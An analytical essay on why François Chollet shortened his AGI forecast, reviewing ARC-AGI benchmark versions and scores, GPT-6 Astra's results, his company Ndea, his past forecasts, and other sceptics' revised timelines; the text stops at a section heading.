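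The system Chollet had described in June would address the problem Patel had raised by storing what it learned as pieces of program in the library. It could then keep a new skill without retraining the whole network, and other copies of the system could use the same library. Chollet and Patel agreed that the models of 2025 lacked something essential, but Chollet thought researchers had a plausible way to supply it. A library of programs seems well suited to skills with exact rules. It is less obvious how the library would store an editor's sense of which pauses are funny, because that belongs to the intuitive type of abstraction, so the neural network would probably have to keep learning as well.

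### How ARC-AGI-2 differs from the first test

The strongest evidence against a short timeline came from Chollet's organisation, which found that the reasoning models that had done so well on ARC-AGI-1 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI-2* how and why they made the new test. They started work on it in late 2021, long before reasoning models existed, because the original test had weaknesses besides its openness to brute-force search. Over four competitions, contestants had received roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and each score revealed a little about what those tasks contained. The test also could not measure ability above the level of strong human solvers, who scored over 97% without much effort.

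The new version keeps the coloured grids, the handful of demonstrations and the two attempts. It has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. According to ARC Prize, the designers removed every old evaluation task that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved. They also studied where reasoning models went wrong and wrote new tasks targeting those weaknesses.

Most of the new tasks require the solver to combine several rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* estimates that most tasks in the first version took only one or two steps of reasoning. Chollet and colleagues give these examples from the second:

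- The solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured shapes, and fits each one into the hole that matches it.
- The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the previous one ended up.
- The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.
- Coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key. A shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes, and so on.

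The last example requires the solver to treat the rectangles as symbols that have meaning only within that puzzle. ARC Prize found that models checked such figures for symmetry and other visual patterns but failed to assign them a meaning.

Brute-force search also becomes impractical as combinations get longer. With 50 basic operations, a computer that tests a million programs a second can try every six-step program in a little over four hours. Trying every ten-step program would take it about 3,100 years.

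### Four hundred people in a conference room

Chollet and colleagues tested the tasks on 407 members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They typically spent a little over two minutes on a task and solved 62% of those they attempted. Occupation, programming experience and mathematical background made no clear difference to how well they did, which supports the claim that the test does not depend on specialised knowledge.

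The organisers kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. They also balanced the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. This improved on the first version, where a system could score much higher on the public tasks than on the hidden ones simply because the public tasks were easier.

ARC Prize summarised the results as "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2". This is true of the group as a whole because the organisers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. About nine or ten people attempted each task, according to ARC Prize. If ten people try a puzzle that only one person in five can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is about 62%, so fairly hard puzzles would often be kept. The average person scores much lower than 100%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2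 benchmark*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the average as 60%.

### The first scores

When ARC Prize launched the test, its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote in a statement that Willison reproduces that pure language models scored 0% and reasoning systems only single digits. The first of these figures was slightly too low. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, although that amounts to only one or two tasks. By 14 May 2025, Chollet and colleagues had these results from the semi-private sets:

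| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| The ARChitects' 2024 contest entry | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini, medium setting | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Winner of the 2020 contest (brute-force search) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| o1-pro, low setting | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

o3 scored three times as high as the brute-force program from 2020 on the old test, but led it by less than two tasks out of 120 on the new one. Chollet and colleagues regard any score below 5% as noise, so the table doesn't establish which of these systems was best. Still, the results show that the kind of adaptation that worked on puzzles with one or two steps mostly failed on puzzles with several interacting rules.

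o3 also cost more per task than people did. The Decoder reported, from the launch figures, that a panel of people solved every task at about $17 per task, while o3's low-compute version scored 4% at about $200 per task. That is $5,000 for each task o3 got right. More computing power might have raised the score, but when ARC Prize tested the released models at high settings in April, they failed to answer or ran out of time on most tasks.

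The low scores are weaker evidence against Chollet's estimate than they first appear. The designers had written tasks around the known weaknesses of existing models, so those models were bound to do badly at first. Chollet had also predicted in December 2024, before he shortened his timeline, that o3 would struggle with the new version. Such a gap can also close quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, the best hidden-task score by a commercial model rose from 14% to 87.5% within a few months of 2024.

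Scores did rise before the end of 2025. That year's ARC Prize contest ran on ARC-AGI-2 from March to November, with $700,000 for the first team to reach 85%. Each entry had 12 hours on four graphics processors, or about $50 of computing power, for 240 tasks. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 1,455 teams took part, and the winner, NVARC, scored 24.03%. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. NVARC's entry cost roughly 20 cents a task, and its score was about eight times o3's score in the spring, though still well under half the human average.

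## 2026: the estimate settles on 2030 or the early 2030s

In March 2026 Chollet put AGI at 2030 or the early 2030s, about when he expected ARC Prize to release a sixth or seventh version of its test. In September he said progress was faster than he had expected, but he does not appear to have named a new year since.

Chollet gave the March estimate in *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a 27 March episode of Y Combinator's Lightcone podcast. He reached it by extrapolating from current progress and investment, including investment in alternatives to language models.

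Chollet's estimated date had hardly moved since August 2025, when "about five years" pointed to August 2030. If he had halved the remaining time again, as he did between 2024 and 2025, his estimate would have been late 2028. The wait was shorter in March 2026 mainly because seven months had passed, and "the early 2030s" could mean a longer wait.

The version numbers fit the date: ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025 and the third in March 2026, so at one a year the sixth would appear in 2029 and the seventh in 2030. The numbers also imply that Chollet expected AI systems to master several more versions before AGI. A high score on the current test would therefore give him a reason to change his forecast only if it came earlier than he expected.

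### Investment in other methods

Chollet's company, Ndea, is working on one alternative to language models. According to Summify's automated summary of the interview, it is a form of machine learning in which the finished model is a short program instead of a curve with a vast number of parameters. Gradient descent does not work on a program made of separate instructions, so Ndea is developing a replacement that Chollet calls symbolic descent. He expects the resulting programs to need less training data, run more efficiently and handle new cases better.

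The idea draws on minimum description length, the principle that the shortest model of some data is the one most likely to fit future data. Chollet's 2019 example of points on a line shows that this can fail, but the principle may still be a good guide on average, which is all Ndea needs.

According to the same summary, Chollet gave the approach only a 10 to 15% chance of early success. If so, his date can hardly depend on Ndea alone, and he must think it fairly likely that someone else will reach AGI, either by improving language models or some other way. He mentioned genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly alter and combine the best ones, and thought they might produce comparable breakthroughs with comparable resources.

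He also suggested that the core of an AGI might take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge. This fits awkwardly with a forecast based on investment, because spending trends are much more useful for predicting when companies will finish a large engineering project than when somebody will think of a short program. In 2024 he had told Carroll that the timing was unpredictable for much the same reason.

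### Progress where computers can check the answer

AI had made plenty of progress since August 2025. In spring 2025, o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By December the best scores had reached 40 to 50%, Knoop said in a press article that funkervogt reposted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think then scored 84.6%, well above the human average of about 60%. Coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, had also improved quickly.

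Chollet attributed these gains to training in areas where a computer can check the answer, not to higher fluid intelligence. For programming, such training works roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model a programming task that comes with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does its job.
2. The model writes many solutions, each with its own chain of reasoning.
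3. A computer runs the tests and marks every solution as a pass or a failure.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to passes more likely in future.

Nobody has to grade the work by hand, so developers can repeat the procedure on an enormous scale. Chollet said that models trained this way also learn to predict what code will do when it runs. No program can mark a business plan or a funeral speech right or wrong in the same way, and he considers language models much more limited in areas like these.

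An ARC puzzle also has an answer that a computer can check. Chollet believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing power in 2025 to prepare models for ARC-AGI-2, using the public puzzles to generate many more. He called this "preemptive brute forcing", because the developer tries to guess every possible task in advance. His claim is an outsider's estimate about OpenAI, and it was a Google model that scored 84.6%. But the method is plausible, and he had already warned Patel in 2024 that it could make a high score meaningless.

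With this explanation, he could accept that AI was becoming much more useful without expecting AGI any sooner. Others could also test the explanation, because if the models had mostly been trained on certain kinds of task, they should do badly on a new kind that people find easy.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive" fluid intelligence, since the solver receives the demonstrations and only has to work out the rule. In the third version, the player has to gather information by acting.

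A simple invented example of this kind of game has a grey block, a wall with a gap in it and four buttons. The player presses each button and finds that two move the block and one turns it. The fourth seems to do nothing until the block touches a coloured square. The player has to guess that the aim is to get the block through the gap, work out which way round it fits, and plan the moves. The next level might add a second block that moves in the opposite direction.

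ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities the games involve: exploring, building a predictive model of the game, choosing a goal, and planning and carrying out the steps. Like the earlier tests, the games assume only core knowledge. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so a program that finds the solution after thousands of random moves scores very low. The hidden games also differ considerably from the public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for.

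People solved every game, but the leading models scored under 1% at launch. This strongly supported Chollet's explanation, because models had just outscored the average person on ARC-AGI-2, yet almost none of that ability carried over to games that people could work out for themselves.

### ARC-AGI-3 falls in six months

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model each screen of the game and passes its moves back. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

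| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The older model's scores suggest that Astra's result owed more to the new model than to the harness, contrary to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. An OpenAI employee, commenting in *GPT-6 Astra*, a Hacker News thread started by kibae, estimated Sol's score with the harness at 30%. If that is about right, the harness added some 22 points to Sol's score, and replacing Sol with Astra added another 70. The estimate also suggests that the very low scores at launch were partly due to the harness, so they were weaker evidence of low fluid intelligence than they had seemed.

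Astra was also efficient by the test's own measure, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. With the standard harness, more reasoning made the test cheaper to run. Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because Astra thought more before each move and needed fewer moves. By contrast, when OpenAI tested o3 on the first version of the test, each small gain required far more computing power.

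The latest scores are higher still. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter. In the contest results of 4 December, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model had the highest score, 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's winning score. All the winning programs are open source and run offline, so high scores on ARC-AGI-2 no longer require a commercial model.

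### Does his explanation still hold?

Chollet could say that ARC-AGI-3 is checkable too. A game records whether the player has finished a level, so a developer could generate thousands of games and reward a model for winning them. His formula would count what the model learned this way as prior knowledge and lower its intelligence score. But the number of moves a model makes in the test doesn't show how much it practised beforehand. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI had trained Astra on.

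But Chollet and his colleagues had designed the hidden games to resist this sort of preparation. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. This looks a lot like the program-like reasoning that Chollet had argued since 2017 machines would need. If Astra learned general methods for modelling new games in this way, its practice gave it more than memorised answers.

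Astra's other results were uneven. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on a broad index of abilities, the same as Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that it came first on another broad index, from the research group Epoch AI, but scored about 80 rating points below Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. On the usual rating scale, that gap means Sol would win about 61% of direct comparisons with Astra.

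Chollet's explanation roughly predicts this pattern, in which a model improves greatly at puzzles and mathematics but gets worse at office work. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also expected the model to do best where answers are verifiable. But Astra also did worse than Sol on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, so the pattern is not perfect.

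Mathematics is a harder case for him. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so the subject suits this kind of training well. But in September OpenAI published a solution by one of its internal models to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), that model was more capable than Astra, which then formalised and verified the proof.

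Astra produced new mathematics of its own. Mathematicians had already proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. A commenter in kibae's thread noted that a preprint by Julia Stadlmann had just lowered this bound to 240 when OpenAI announced that Astra had lowered it to 186.

The models can't have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had written them. Automatic checking helps explain why such breakthroughs came in mathematics before other fields, but the models may still have used fluid intelligence to find the proofs. In 2024 Chollet told Patel he was looking for many cases of a model adapting to a task that was new to it. An unsolved problem is about as new as a task can be, even if the methods that solve it are familiar.

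Efficiency is a better argument for his side. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra solved two of 68 open problems in a new benchmark, at up to $300 per attempt, and that additional runs cost more than $220,000. A checker makes many failed attempts affordable because it picks out the one that works. In most jobs, somebody would have to inspect every attempt, so a worker who failed that often would be no use.

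### A faster pace but no new year

Chollet commented on Astra's result in a post that a reader copied into kibae's thread. When ARC Prize released the third version of its test, he had told people who asked that a leading model would master it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. It took six months, which he wrote was "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He added that the speed of progress would surprise many people.

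Pixel Magazine, citing The Decoder, says Chollet also brought his AGI forecast forward, but does not say to what year. The copied post is about how soon a model would master the test and does not mention a date for AGI. One test is not enough to show that progress on everything else he thinks AGI requires is also twice as fast as he had assumed in March. If it were, his estimate would fall to about 2028 or 2029, but there is no sign that he has made this calculation.

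Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said outright that AGI had already arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize warned against treating a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. The benchmark is a set of short games, which cover only a small part of what people can learn to do.

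Chollet does not appear to have said publicly what the year's mathematical proofs mean for his timeline.

In October, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured his much harsher claim that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. The claim dates from 2024, as Voss (2026) noted nine days later in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, but it could easily be mistaken for a reaction to Astra, which had been released a month before the article. Chollet made it before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and more than a year before he told Patel that researchers were now pursuing the right ideas.

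## Which evidence explains the revision

Chollet said he expected AGI sooner because models could now adapt while working on a task, which they could not do before. Most of the record supports this explanation, but he had already praised an early form of this ability in June 2024, and by his own recollection he still thought AGI was about ten years away that August.

### The test he set in advance

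In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw them adapt on the spot to many tasks that were new to them. He also wanted any AI technique to pick up new skills efficiently. He would consider a system that did both to be on the path to AGI.

Six months later he thought o3 had met the first condition. In his December 2024 analysis for ARC Prize, he wrote that it "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", meaning that earlier models could not recombine what they knew while answering. Even in the cheaper run, o3 had solved about 330 of the 400 public puzzles, which is a lot of cases, but all of the same kind of puzzle.

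o3 did not meet the second condition. It wrote about 250,000 words per puzzle even in the cheaper run. More than a year later, Chollet and colleagues still thought that the reasoning of the leading models was limited by what the models already knew. So the missing ability had arrived only in part, and he shortened his estimate anyway.

### The order of events

If test-time adaptation explains the change, Chollet should have shortened his estimate after he saw it work. But he had already seen it work when he spoke to Patel. By then, Jack Cole was retraining a small model on each puzzle and had reached about 35% on ARC.

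By August 2024, Chollet had not seen the same ability in a large commercial model, or at anything like human level. He saw both in the November contest results and the December o3 preview. In his June 2025 talk, according to The Decoder, he dated the field's shift to test-time adaptation to 2024. He had already known for months that such adaptation was possible, so the timing fits his explanation if what was new to him was how well it worked and how widely developers could use it.

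Chollet may have changed his mind almost at once. In the December analysis, he predicted that systems like o3 would compete with human workers on cost "within a fairly short timeline". He gave no date for AGI, but he seems not to have expected a long wait.

ARC Prize's next results, in April 2025, were worse. The released o3 scored at most 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and at most 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet had warned in December 2024 that o3 might score under 30% on the new test, but even he had probably not expected a result this low. Someone following only the scores would have had good reason to lengthen their estimate that spring.

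Chollet still gave his shorter estimate in August. This makes sense if he cared mainly about whether models could adapt at all and expected engineers to improve that ability once it existed. It also makes sense if something other than test results changed his mind.

### A two-stage model

A simple model shows how a partial breakthrough could take several years off an estimate. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and Chollet has not presented his estimate this way. Suppose AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. The time to AGI, $T$, is then the expected wait for the idea, $W$, plus the time needed to develop it, $D$:

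$$T = W + D$$

With five years for each, AGI is ten years away. If researchers are equally likely to find the idea at any time, and the average wait is five years, they have about an 18% chance of finding it in the next year. If they fail, the average wait is still five years, because they have learned nothing about how close they are. The estimate therefore stays at ten years until somebody finds the idea, then drops to five.

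This model would reconcile two of Chollet's statements about 2024. He told Carroll that the missing invention might come the following year and that its timing was unpredictable, and he later recalled having an estimate of about ten years.

If the idea arrives only in part, the wait gets shorter but does not disappear. The table shows how three different ten-year estimates would change:

| Wait + development | If the whole idea arrives | If half the wait disappears | Share of the wait that must disappear to reach five years |
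|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 8 years | 8 years | 9 years | Not possible |
| 5 + 5 years | 5 years | 7.5 years | All of it |
| 8 + 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | Five eighths |

The news can account for the whole drop from ten years to five only if it removed five years of waiting for the missing idea. If Chollet's original estimate was five years of waiting and five of development, the whole idea would have had to arrive, but in August 2025 he still thought the core of the solution might be a couple of years off. A partial idea is enough only if most of the original ten years was waiting. For example, seven years of waiting and three of development would become two and three, which matches his August remarks. Otherwise he must also have cut the time he allowed for development, perhaps because so many more people were now working on ideas he liked.

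A forecast based on computing power normally changes more slowly. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI will take 10,000 times as much effective computing power as today's systems use, and that this power grows tenfold every two and a half years. The wait is again ten years, and after a year of growth at that rate it is nine. If growth that year is instead 10% faster and the forecaster expects it to stay that way, the wait is about eight. It would fall to five only if growth were two-thirds faster and the forecaster expected that to continue.

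In the same month as Chollet's new estimate, Greenblatt, whose GPT-4o system had scored 50% on ARC, published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). He based his assessment on trends in measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR records how long people need for software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but it doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

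Greenblatt had thought the leading models might reach eight-hour tasks by August, but they did not. He concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate but included no very large jumps. In the example above, a permanent 50% speed-up would cut ten years to under six, so trend-based forecasts can move sharply too. But a few months of faster progress is weak evidence that the speed-up is permanent.

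The two-stage model also fits how Chollet responded to later ARC-AGI-2 scores. They rose steeply between August 2025 and March 2026, reaching 84.6%, but his estimated date for AGI hardly changed. He attributed the gains to heavy training on checkable problems. In the model, such training is not a new idea, so it does not change $W$.

Outsiders can't check a forecast made this way because it depends on Chollet's own judgment of whether an idea has arrived and how much of the problem it solves, rather than on computing power, which anyone can measure.

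### Did he follow other experts?

There is little evidence that Chollet's estimate simply shifted along with those of other AI researchers. Voss cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents therefore shared Chollet's main doubt, but researchers who share it can still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

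Forecasters also moved in different directions. Voss reports that in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, changed his median date from 2027 to 2034. If Chollet had been basing his estimate on those of prominent forecasters, he might have lengthened it that March, but he kept it at 2030 or the early 2030s.

Many people saw the o3 result when Chollet did. If some of them also shortened their timelines, that would not mean he copied them, because they could all have been reacting to the same evidence.

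### Did he make AGI easier to reach?

Chollet's definition of intelligence stayed much the same, so his estimate probably didn't fall because he adopted an easier definition. In 2019 he defined it as efficient skill acquisition, and in June 2024 he told Patel that general intelligence meant mastering any skill quickly from very little data. When he announced his company Ndea in January 2025, its goal was AI that learns at least as efficiently as people do.

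His criterion for AGI became stricter. In June 2024 he said that scoring 80% on ARC would "quite possibly" mean AI was on track for AGI. After o3 passed 80%, he said AGI would have arrived only when nobody could create tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI. He also began to describe the first ARC test as a minimal one. A stricter criterion should have made his estimate later, so the change of definition does not explain why it became earlier.

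A change in Chollet's standard for ARC might explain why his AGI estimate did not move even earlier. By the standard he set in 2020, o3 would have put AGI almost within reach.

### His stake in Ndea

Chollet left Google after about ten years and announced Ndea with Mike Knoop on 15 January 2025, less than four weeks after the o3 result. The company combines deep learning with program synthesis, the approach he has preferred since 2017. Y Combinator's company profile, *Ndea*, lists a team of 15 and describes the firm as "entirely focused on developing and operationalizing AGI". It gives the founding year as 2024, so he probably decided to start the company before he saw o3's scores, or very soon afterwards.

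A founder has reason to give an optimistic estimate such as five years, because few investors or recruits would join a small laboratory whose founder expected results in 30. The launch material was also optimistic about the method. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*, the company compared program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning in 2012, the year a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the deep learning boom. In 2019 Chollet had told Fridman that comparing program synthesis even to deep learning in the 1990s was too optimistic.

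By that analogy, program synthesis had advanced about 20 years in just over five. The analogy also suggests a slower timetable than his own, because ChatGPT came out ten years after the 2012 contest, and ten years from Ndea's launch would be 2035.

SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Chollet as saying at the launch that "every frontier AI lab" was exploring program synthesis, another claim that suited the company. If he believed this, he had reason to expect AGI sooner. But laboratories rarely publish such work, and by then he was using "program synthesis" broadly enough to include reasoning models.

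He also hoped to build AI that could keep improving "with no bottlenecks in sight". This is hard to reconcile with his argument in a 2017 essay that a self-improving system always runs into another bottleneck. The hope seems to reflect his ambition as a founder more than a considered change in his theory.

On the other hand, Chollet gave Ndea only "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough, and in March 2026 he put its chance of early success at 10 to 15%. Someone skewing his forecasts to attract money would probably have given higher odds. A short timeline also helps a small company only if people believe its own method will win, because there is less reason to back a team of 15 if OpenAI or Google reaches AGI by 2030.

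The same suspicion applies to his gloomier statements, because in 2024 he was promoting a contest that depended on people believing the field was stuck. ARC Prize headlined its *2024 University Tour* page (2024) "AGI Progress Has Stalled" and told students they could change that. In both years his public view suited what he was promoting, so the difference may partly reflect what he chose to emphasise. But he had held the underlying view of deep learning since 2017, before he had a contest or a company to promote.

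The o3 result best explains why Chollet's estimate got shorter. It was surprising, it concerned the ability he had named in advance, and he wrote about its importance the same day. His stake in Ndea is a weaker explanation, but it could have affected how much the estimate shortened, since the ARC results don't support five years any more than seven.

### What would separate the explanations

An estimate dated to late 2024 would help most in explaining the revision. If Chollet was still saying ten years in early December and had switched to five by January, o3 would be the obvious cause. If he was already saying five while planning Ndea, before o3, the case that self-interest drove the change would be much stronger. His April 2025 discussion of timelines with Knoop gives a latest date for the change, but it came after both the o3 result and the founding of Ndea, so it doesn't show which explanation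 is right.

Interviewers could also ask him when he would expect AGI if Ndea closed tomorrow, or what he would have estimated in August 2025 if o3 had scored 30%. A large change in his estimate in the first case would suggest that he was counting heavily on his own company, while a large change in the second would support his own account.

Future events may also help explain the revision. If someone publishes a clear advance in program synthesis and Chollet immediately brings his date forward, he is probably basing his forecast on ideas. If Ndea fails and he keeps his estimate of about 2030, his stake in the company probably had little effect on it.

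### The argument over his record

In August 2025 Chollet denied ever saying that deep learning had hit a wall or that models could not reason. His critics think he changed his position and does not want to admit it.

Chollet's interview with Patel supports much of his defence. He said there that he had been making two claims for years, that scaling up deep learning would keep producing useful results and that it would not lead to AGI. The first claim is inconsistent with thinking that deep learning had stopped progressing. He was also willing to call it "reasoning" when language models put new numbers into a stored template.

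But he came close to saying what he denied. He also told Patel that "existing technology has reached a plateau", which is not very different from hitting a wall, and the 2024 tour page said that the world was no closer to true general intelligence than in 2017. His position is consistent because he distinguished skill, which was still rising, from intelligence, which was not, but many people who heard him in 2024 would have missed the distinction.

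The critics' best evidence is what Chollet said about the kind of system that could work. He told Patel that a language model was "intrinsically limited" and that going further would take a different type of model. Six months later he wrote that o3 had overcome the limitation. He reconciled the two statements by describing o3 as a program search guided by a language model. Willison also doubted that o3 still counted as an LLM. Chollet's critique held unless o3 was an LLM, in which case he was wrong about how far a language model could go with the right training.

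Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, repeats his older critique. He writes that he began pointing out these problems in 2017 and that scaling has brought no progress on them, even though models are now four or five orders of magnitude larger. For example, he says language models add numbers correctly only about 70% of the time unless they can run code. But his claim that deep-learning models cannot write new programs "on their own" does not rule out systems that also use search.

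Chollet was more consistent about what AI systems lacked than about how hard it would be to add. OpenAI released o1-preview only three months after he had called deliberate reasoning the hard part.

Others accept his critique of language models but doubt his date, arguing that the two are independent. They say AGI in five years requires program synthesis to be the right approach and researchers to solve the remaining problems in time. Someone who gave each condition a 50% chance would give the forecast only 25%.

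They also point out that other well-known critics of language models back different replacements. Yann LeCun favours models that learn how the world works, Jeff Hawkins favours designs copied from the brain's cortex, and Richard Sutton favours learning by trial and error. Counting Chollet, at most one of the four can be right unless the answer is a mixture, so a good argument against language models does little to show which replacement will work or when.

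This is a sound reason to treat his critique and his date separately. It also means that people who expect scaled-up language models to become AGI can't simply cite his five-year estimate as support, because he assumed scaling would not be enough when he made it. But the objection overstates how much he relies on his own method, given the low odds he gave Ndea. He has explained much less about how anyone else would reach AGI.

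### How his earlier forecasts turned out

Chollet made several forecasts in 2023 and 2024 that people can now check:

| Forecast | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models will improve tremendously in quality and cost within a few years | January 2023 | Met |
| Their commercial success will fall short of the optimistic case, and may be limited to niches such as copywriting | January 2023 | Missed on niches, otherwise open |
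| If progress stays slow, AI will not learn as efficiently as people for at least five years | May 2024 | Open until May 2029 |
| A language model is unlikely to score 80% on ARC within a year | June 2024 | Missed |
| GPT-5 will probably come out at the end of 2024 and be no real improvement on GPT-4 | June 2024 | Missed |
| A second version of ARC will come out in 2024 | June 2024 | Missed by three months |
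| There will be more software engineers in five years | June 2024 | Open until June 2029 |
| o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | December 2024 | Met |

The commercial forecast is hard to score because Chollet gave both an optimistic and a pessimistic case. Companies now use language models to write, run and correct software, which goes far beyond the marketing niche in the pessimistic case. But that case also included a bubble, which could still burst.

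The ARC forecast counts as a miss because o3 reached 87.5% in six months. o3 had trained on 300 ARC puzzles, but this does not change the verdict, since Chollet's condition about such training concerned what a high score would mean, not whether a model would reach one. A stricter judge could insist on a model that people could use, and the o3 that OpenAI released had reached only 53%. Chollet had also said that 80% might happen, but he gave no probability. We therefore can't tell how wrong he was, since the miss would be much worse if he had put the chance at 5% than if he had put it at 40%.

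GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about 29 months after GPT-4 and about eight months later than he had guessed. Even at METR's historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, the length of tasks that leading models could handle would have grown about eighteenfold between the two releases. Chollet was closer to the truth about the effect of model size alone, as GPT-4.5's low score on ARC-AGI-1 showed.

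Chollet's December 2024 warning about ARC-AGI-2 was right by a wide margin, at least for the versions of o3 that ARC Prize tested. He also predicted that a smart person would score over 95% without training. That was probably too high, since members of the public later solved 62% of the tasks they attempted, although he was not talking about the average person.

The May 2024 forecast may never be properly tested, because it applied only if progress stayed slow, and progress has not stayed slow. GPT-6 Astra has since used fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3. On its page about the model, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, calling this a "step change" that included how efficiently the model learned. But the comparison with human testers doesn't count Astra's earlier practice or energy use. ARC Prize estimated that a human brain uses about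 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game.

Chollet's forecast about software engineers assumed that models could not solve unfamiliar programming problems, and that companies would stop needing engineers if models could. The second assumption may be too simple, because cheaper software could lead companies to want much more of it, and people would still have to decide what to build. The number of engineers could therefore rise even if Chollet was wrong about what models can do.

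Whenever Chollet was wrong about what AI could do, he had underestimated how much it would achieve and how soon. He was more accurate when he predicted that a newly designed test would expose a weakness. This pattern would be a reason to shorten his timeline even without a theory about missing ideas, but he does not appear to have cited it as one. His two open forecasts both fall due in the spring or early summer of 2029, about a year before he expects AGI.

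## How other sceptics revised their estimates

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel said he expected superintelligence by 2030, 15 months after he had doubted Chollet's five-year estimate for AGI. Other well-known doubters have changed their estimates much less. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still thinks AGI may not arrive until the next century. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, says AGI is years away and gives no date.

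These people are waiting for different things, so nobody can simply rank their dates:

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | What has to arrive | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Chollet | About ten years (August 2024, as he recalled it) | 2030 or the early 2030s (March 2026) | A machine that learns new skills as efficiently as people do | Models can adapt to a task while they work on it, as o3 did |
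| Dwarkesh Patel | 2032, at even odds (June 2025) | By 2030 (November 2026) | In 2025, AI that learns any office job as a person does; in 2026, AI as good as the best experts in every field | AI's results in mathematics, and signs that AI is speeding up AI research |
| Ege Erdil | About 2045 (April 2025) | 2040 (November 2026) | In 2025, AI that can replace any remote worker; in 2026, full automation | Doubts that an intelligence explosion will come soon |
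| Geoffrey Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more (before 2023) | 5 to 20 years (May 2023) | AI that is smarter than people | The abilities of large language models |
| Yann LeCun | Not within five years (late 2023) | Years away, no date (February 2026) | Human-level intelligence, including a grasp of the physical world | Models that learn from text do not learn how the world works |
| Gary Marcus | Not by 2029 (2022) | Probably this century (2026) | Intelligence as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person's | Neural networks break down on cases unlike their training data |

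### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

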